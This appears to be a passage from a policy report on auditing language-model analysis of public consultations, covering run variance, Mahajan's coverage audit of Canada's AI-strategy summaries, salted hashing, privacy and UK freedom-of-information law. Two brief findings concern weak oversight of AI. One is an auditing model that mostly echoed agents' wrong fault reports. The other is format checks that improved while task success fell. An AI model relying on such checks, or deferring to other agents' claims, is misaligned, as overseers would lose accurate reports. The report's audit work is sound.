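Models can also change a result by writing the analysis code differently. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to calculate how often each department reappointed people and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. They tested each model with two ways of giving instructions and four temperatures, and ran each of the 48 combinations ten times. Only 42 combinations were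 distinct, because one model ignored the temperature setting.

Most completed runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. But the estimated slope varied in size and sign, and a few runs would have supported a different conclusion. The differences came mostly from decisions the instructions left open, such as how to sort records and handle missing values. A department that has a model write its counting code should therefore specify how to treat blank answers, duplicates and late responses.

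Rankings need a separate check because they can look more certain than the figures behind them. In Sarkar's ranking of eight models by consistency, the average overlap between runs ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. The runs did not all match in 72% of the prompt and model combinations. Sarkar then redrew the set of prompts at random thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A consultation's ranking of themes could easily have the same weakness, with a clear top theme and an almost arbitrary order in the middle.

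### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Bootstrap intervals like CAT's come from resampling the labelled responses. Every resample uses the same labels, so the intervals can't show what another run or model would have produced.

Adding more responses narrows a bootstrap interval but does not correct a model's overcounting. In the cost example, the model counted 640 mentions among 2,000 responses when the true number was 600. A 95% bootstrap interval would run from about 599 to 681, which barely includes the true number. With ten times as many responses, the model would count 6,400 and the interval would run from about 6,270 to 6,530, well above the true 6,000.

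Messing explains this by splitting the uncertainty into parts. Leaving out the terms for combined effects, the variance of a reported average is

σ²(responses)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(models)/M + σ²(runs)/(N × V × M × R)

for N responses, V prompt wordings, M models and R runs of each. Most consultations use one prompt and one model, so V and M are both 1, and the second and third terms stay the same size however many people respond. The last term is usually tiny, which is why extra reruns add so little.

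In Messing's test on preferences between chatbot replies, intervals meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Messing advises treating intervals based only on reruns as the minimum uncertainty.

### What a department could publish

A department could map the responses to the same approved theme list five times with its main model and at least once with a model from another developer. Cui and Alexander similarly recommend repeated runs and models from at least two providers. Five runs of the Scottish analysis on an open model would cost about £35, based on the earlier estimate of £7 per run.

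The department should choose the models, prompts and number of runs before it sees any results, and publish every run. Baumann and colleagues found that someone could reverse the direction of 68% of true effects by choosing among the tested models and a few prompt wordings.

The results might look like this hypothetical table:

| Theme | Count over five runs | Second model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
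| Cost | 631–652 | 598 | 1st every time |
| Safety | 441–463 | 472 | 2nd or 3rd |
| Travel | 436–455 | 489 | 2nd or 3rd |
| Noise | 118–139 | 51 | 4th every time |

The report could then state that cost was the most common concern, in roughly 600 to 650 responses, and that safety and travel came next in no clear order. Noise kept its rank, but one model counted more than twice as many mentions as the other. Officials could resolve this difference by reading every response that either model labelled as mentioning noise, which would take an hour or two.

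The team could combine the runs with Sarkar's method to include uncertainty about who responded. For each draw, the software would pick one of the two models and one of its runs, then redraw the responses and rank the themes. If two themes swapped places in more than, say, 5% of the draws, the report should not rank one above the other.

Officials can't limit their checks to the responses on which the models disagree, because when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. If the models keep disagreeing about one theme, its definition may be the cause. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends revisiting the categories in such cases. Officials might merge two overlapping themes, or add a rule for classifying responses such as "I can't afford the bus".

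The team should repeat theme generation separately, before officials approve the list of themes. It could do five runs and show officials every theme, with the number of runs in which each appeared. Officials shouldn't drop a theme just because it appeared in only one run, since it could be a rare but important objection.

All these ranges describe the model's labels before anyone corrects them. Scottish reviewers made more than 2,400 corrections, and that many could easily move a total outside the range from five runs. The department should therefore publish the corrected count beside the range.

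## What outsiders can check from the published record

A department can publish ranges and corrected counts without revealing anyone's answer, but outsiders can't tell from totals whether it described the answers fairly. They need the answers themselves, and Canada has published some.

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal ministry, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants. ISED used Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash to sort the answers, and took some of the report's text directly from the models' output. It published the answers online with names removed, but did not publish its prompts.

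### How well the Canadian summaries covered the answers

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audits two of the report's summaries, one on education and skills and the other on safe AI and public trust. Each summary is six sentences long. The audit used 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. A record is one person's answers on one topic, and 2,392 people answered on both.

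The method relies on an embedding model, which is software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A record's coverage is its similarity to the closest summary sentence:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the list for record i and sⱼ is the list for summary sentence j. Suppose somebody wrote "Keep chatbots out of classrooms and hire more teachers", and the comment's similarities to the six education sentences were 0.22, 0.35, 0.18, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28. Its coverage would be 0.35, the highest of the six, which is well below the topic average of 0.51.

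Coverage scores mean little without a baseline. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their responses as a summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random responses had higher average coverage than the official summaries (0.565 versus 0.514 on education, and 0.579 versus 0.533 on trust), so Mahajan concluded that the summaries did worse than chance. But a whole response can be much longer than a summary sentence and touch on more subjects.

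The latest version of Mahajan's paper compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The summaries had higher average coverage than the random text, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. This finding replaces the April headline result, which was the opposite.

The April version also described 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as effectively excluded. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of cases fall below that line however good the summary is, so readers can learn almost nothing about the summaries from these figures.

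Coverage was related to opinion. If it weren't, about 16% of every group would fall below the line. In the April version, which grouped the responses by meaning, 79% of a group critical of educational technology and 88% of a group that distrusted technology and those who oversee it fell below the line, compared with none of the 335 people who wrote about workforce skills. In the latest version, low coverage is also concentrated in criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

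The education summary opens by saying that respondents "had a clear view" in favour of teaching digital literacy to everyone and advanced AI skills to specialists. But three of the nine groups in the April version, with 864 of the 2,496 people, were critical of educational technology, sceptical of AI in education or opposed to AI in society. That count is rough because GPT-4o-mini named each group after reading ten typical responses. ISED's report says elsewhere that people were divided, and its trust summary mentions strong scepticism about generative AI.

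Lack of space doesn't fully explain the gaps. Mahajan built summaries of the same length from participants' own text, using one part of the submissions to choose the text and the rest to score it. These summaries covered both the average submission and the worst-covered ones better than the official summaries did. The test shows that ISED could have covered more views in the same space, though a string of quotations might still make a poor report.

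### How much depends on the embedding model

In the April version, Mahajan repeated the scoring with two other embedding models. The same groups came out worst each time, but individual scores were less stable. Their rank correlation with the original scores, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. The models agreed on whether a person fell below the line 86% to 91% of the time, so the result for roughly one person in ten depended on the choice of model. But even two models that each picked 16% of people at random would agree about 73% of the time.

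A journalist could therefore report that critics of educational technology were poorly covered, but shouldn't tell a particular respondent that the summary left them out. Even for groups, low coverage is only a reason to read the answers. Mahajan gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which is arguably fair but only moderately similar to the original.

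High coverage can also mislead, because sentences with opposite meanings can be similar, such as "AI belongs in every classroom" and "AI belongs in no classroom." Mahajan tried to catch such reversals by having GPT-4o-mini compare each summary sentence with the ten closest responses. It flagged one education sentence, which described critical thinking as more important than narrow technical training. In the closest responses, people wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training in AI. On the trust topic, repeated runs gave conflicting results so often that Mahajan left those results out of the main analysis.

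### What the audit could do without the prompts

For the audit, Mahajan needed the published answers and summaries and an embedding model. The audit didn't use ISED's prompts, labels or language models, so it would work just as well after the providers retire all four language models. The main embedding model is an OpenAI product that could also disappear, but the other two embedding models have open weights that anyone can archive.

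ISED's report gave no figures for how many people held each view, so journalists at BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, used a short program to count keywords in the same release. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that words about economic growth appear in 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. The method is crude, since a person who wrote that privacy worries are overblown would count under ethical harms. But anyone can repeat it exactly, and the results undermine the prominence that ISED's report gives to productivity.

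Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, put the 32 reports by the government's expert task force into ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and disagreements. He concluded that ISED's summary had softened the experts' advice and made them look more united than they were. This is weaker evidence than a count, because two chatbots' summaries are no more authoritative than the ministry's, but readers can settle the matter by reading the reports. Scassa, also a law professor, points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that nobody had to wait for an access-to-information request to do any of this, and thinks immediate publication should become standard practice.

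Outsiders can't check ISED's claim that its system put answers into the right categories at least 90% of the time, because the ministry hasn't explained how it measured this. In the opinion article *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Attard-Frost complains that the ministry didn't disclose its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or its procedures for human review.

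The published material can't show why criticism of educational technology got so little space. The models might have missed it, a prompt might have steered them away from it, or officials might have cut it from the draft. Mahajan attributes the gap to the way language models summarise, but people also edited the text, and the audit can't separate the effects of summarising and editing. An audit of the published answers also can't detect bias in how the summaries treated answers the auditor left out. Mahajan removed 154 records, most of them French, so the results don't show how well the summaries reflected what French speakers wrote.

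### When a complete log records a bad analysis

Someone who wanted to know why the criticism disappeared would need the ministry's log, and even a perfect log might not make the answer obvious. Suppose a department prompts the model to "list the opportunities and practical suggestions in these responses". A response that says only that AI has no place in schools offers neither, so a model following the prompt would leave that view out of the theme list. The software would still have recorded every call, the hash chain would be intact, and a replay would give the published counts.

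ThemeFinder could cause a milder version of this problem, because its refinement step rewords themes in neutral terms. If 900 people mention a theme called "use of AI in classrooms", 600 of them to object, the count of 900 is right, but a minister could read it as enthusiasm. The sentiment labels in the 2025 pipeline would have shown the split, so a team using the current version should restore them.

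Automatic checks on the format of replies won't catch such failures. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, a model had to make decisions about consumer complaints, check them and refer difficult ones, sometimes from incomplete or contradictory evidence. In all nine comparisons, the model succeeded at its task less often with this degraded evidence than with clean evidence, yet a larger share of its replies were correctly formatted. Three of those increases could be due to chance. A dashboard that tracked only format would have shown an improvement when the evidence was degraded.

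An inspector can learn much more by comparing parts of the log. Reading the prompt beside the consultation question would show whether the department asked the model for something narrower than it had asked the public. If the model's draft themes omit the opposition to AI in schools, the reason may be in the prompt. Corrections to labels are also worth comparing across groups of respondents. If reviewers removed the cost theme from 40 answers by residents and none by businesses, they may have had good reasons, but they should be able to explain them.

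The inspector should read some of the answers before looking at what the model or the officials concluded. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain run by six AI agents and had another model work out where a fault had started. When none of the agents' reports named the right step, the auditing model found it in only 4% to 9% of cases, because it nearly always chose a step that some agent had suggested. Given the original documents instead of the reports, it found the right step in 60% to 69% of the same cases. But when the agents' conclusions were right, the auditing model did worse without them. People may behave differently from that model, but reading the answers first and the model's reasons second would let an inspector form an independent view and still make use of the model's reasons.

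### Personal details in the log

The parts of the log that would help an inspector most are the hardest to publish. People put stories in their answers that identify them even with their names removed, such as "I'm the only midwife on the island, and I had to close my clinic after my operation".

UK data protection law covers any information about an identifiable living person, and it gives extra protection to details such as health, religion and political opinions. The law still covers answers whose names have been replaced with response numbers, as long as the department has the list that links the two. It also limits how long a public body may keep personal data without a good reason. A foreseeable legal challenge is probably a good reason, but the department should record that reason and set a date for deleting the log.

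Answers also appear in other parts of the record. In theme mapping, each rendered prompt contains 20 answers. The model's reason for a label, a reviewer's note or an example beside a draft theme may also repeat the midwife's story. A department that redacts the answers but publishes the model's reasons without reading them could still make the story public.

Transport for London (TfL) protects people's privacy mainly before the model processes anything. It removes names and contact details, then runs a cleaning process to remove anything else that could identify someone. Software of this kind finds phone numbers and postcodes easily, but it would have more trouble with the midwife. Staff at TfL's supplier can't see the raw data without permission. TfL also says that it doesn't store data in logs "beyond what is needed for the analysis". This is good for privacy, but a full audit trail needs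 more data than that, unless TfL counts later inspection as part of the analysis.

Researchers often keep records that outsiders cannot read. The study of consumer complaints, for example, withheld its raw prompts and replies, and the tool by Tetteh and colleagues stores only hashes of prompts and replies by default. A coverage audit like Mahajan's requires people's actual words, so nobody could carry one out on such releases.

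Canada's ministry, ISED, published the text of the comments and accepted a greater privacy risk. According to Attard-Frost, the public dataset still contains descriptions of people's jobs and employers, along with personal anecdotes that could reveal who wrote them, and ISED doesn't mention screening for these. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) lists Canada among the governments that had previously withheld comments for privacy reasons. It also reports that Australia published 447 of the 510 submissions to its 2023 consultation on responsible AI and withheld others because some people had asked for confidentiality. An audit of the published submissions would miss the other 63, which may include the most sensitive ones.

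At the Scottish reviewers' pace of 23 seconds per answer, reading about 5,700 answers to redact identifying details would take 36 hours. Reading 600,000 would take more than 3,800 hours, so a department with a very large consultation could redact and publish a random sample instead. A sample of 2,000 answers would take about 13 hours to read and would let outsiders estimate a share of 16% to within two percentage points. The department would have to draw the sample with a random seed it couldn't choose.

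### Why a plain hash can give an answer away

If the department published a hash of each answer, it could later show an answer to a court, which could confirm that nobody had changed it. But the hashes could also reveal what people wrote, because anyone can guess an answer, hash the guess and see whether it matches. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could try a million likely answers in less than a thousandth of a second. Short answers such as "No" or "I agree with the proposal" would be found almost immediately. An employer who suspected what a member of staff had written could also confirm a longer answer if they could reproduce its exact wording.

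The remedy is to add a secret random value to each answer before hashing it:

h = H(r || answer)

Here r is the random value, and the other symbols mean the same as in the hash chain formula. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| Response | Answer | Plain hash | Secret value | Hash with secret value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1481 | "No" | 9b2e | 7f03 | 41c8 |
| 1482 | "No" | 9b2e | c5a1 | e07d |

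With plain hashes, an outsider can see that the two people's answers match, and can learn what both wrote by guessing "No". If each hash also includes a secret value r, the outsider would have to guess r as well. If r has 128 random bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. To prove what response 1481 was, the department reveals that answer and its secret value, and the court recomputes the hash, 41c8.

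Each answer needs its own value. If the whole consultation shared one value, identical answers would still have identical hashes, and revealing the value to prove one answer would let anyone test guesses at the others. Programmers call such a value a salt, and they usually store a password's salt next to its hash, where a thief can read both. The department must instead keep the values in its private log and back them up, because a hash can't be used as proof if its value is lost.

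The hash chain that protects a log has the same weakness. An entry such as "Model labels answer 1482 'cost'" is easy to guess, so anyone who had the hashes before and after it could work out the label by testing every theme on the list. The department can avoid this by publishing only the last hash, or by including a random value in every entry.

### Who should see which parts

Since no single release suits everybody, a department could give different people different amounts of the record.

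| Who gets access | What they get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Prompt templates, run manifest, draft and approved theme lists, counts, last hash of the log | Whether the instructions were slanted; which themes officials dropped |
| Everyone, after redaction | Answers, or a random sample of them, with their labels | How well the report covers the answers; how often the labels are wrong |
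| Auditors and courts | The full log, all the answers and the secret values | What happened to a particular answer; whether the public files match the log |

Publishing the material in the first row takes little work, and i.AI has already published its templates. Officials need to check the draft themes for names first, because a theme such as "complaints about Dr Smith's clinic" would identify someone. Labels can also identify people if the file gives each respondent's region and type of organisation. If Orkney has only one clinic owner, for example, people there will know whose labels they are reading. The department can leave out such details or combine small groups.

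A project at the MIT Media Lab uses a similar arrangement for community meetings. Its website gives casual visitors a readable summary and lets more interested readers verify that the quoted voices are real and came from actual events.

These arrangements work better if respondents know about them before they write. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of what people contribute to AI projects, calls for explicit limits on consent and privacy for consultation data, and for records that survive a handover between organisations and suppliers. In an Australian consultation on regulating AI, people could opt out of having AI process their submissions, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). Officials also assessed the privacy risks, redacted the data and checked the AI's output against the original submissions. A department that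 offers an opt-out should record how many people used it and how it counted their answers. Otherwise an inspector who finds 60 answers missing from the log can't tell whether those people opted out or the software failed.

Courts already have some claim to the fullest level of access. In judicial review, a public body owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must explain fully and accurately how it reached its decision. A department can do this by producing the relevant log entries, but if it kept no log, it has to rely on what its officials remember.

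### Freedom of information and archives

Members of the public can also ask for the record. According to *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), if staff at a public authority use AI for their work, the Freedom of Information Act covers both the prompts and the information the AI generates, provided the authority holds them. Past prompts and conversations kept by the tool count as recorded information.

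The Act doesn't require an authority to create information it doesn't hold. This matters for consultations because logging in ThemeFinder is optional, whereas a chat service usually saves conversations by itself. The Act does cover information that a supplier holds on the authority's behalf, so a department can't avoid a request by leaving the log with a contractor. Deleting the log after a request arrives, to prevent its release, is a criminal offence.

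In May 2026, the ICO published further guidance on requests that people write with AI, but said the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements". Authorities report that these requests can be inaccurate or needlessly complicated, which is another reason to publish the prompts and theme lists before anyone asks for them.

A department can refuse to release some of the record. The exemption for personal data would cover most rendered prompts. Under the exemption for policy formulation, officials might withhold draft themes while ministers are still deciding, if the public interest favours secrecy. Once the decision is made, that exemption no longer applies to the statistics that informed it, which would presumably include theme counts. A central department can also refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time,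 but finding one answer takes only minutes if the log is indexed by response number.

Respondents have a separate right under data protection law to see their own personal data, which probably includes the labels a model attached to their answer. The department can comply only if it can still tell which answer was theirs. Thorough anonymisation protects respondents' privacy but also stops them from checking how the software handled their answers. A department could solve this by giving each person a receipt number when they submit.

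The Public Records Act 1958 makes departments responsible for selecting records for permanent preservation and keeping them safe, under the guidance of The National Archives. Departments normally transfer these records to the archives after 20 years. The Act's definition of a record includes information in any form, so it can cover a prompt or a file of labels. But the Act doesn't require departments to preserve every log, and archivists select only a small share of government records. A team that wants its log to survive should therefore file it with the consultation report in the department's official filing system, rather than leave it in a logging tool that nobody will pay for after the project ends.

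Freedom of information requests are a slow way to prepare a legal challenge. An authority has 20 working days to answer, which is about one of the three months a claimant has to apply for judicial review. If it refuses, the claimant must normally ask it to reconsider before complaining to the ICO, and the court deadline could pass before the ICO decides.
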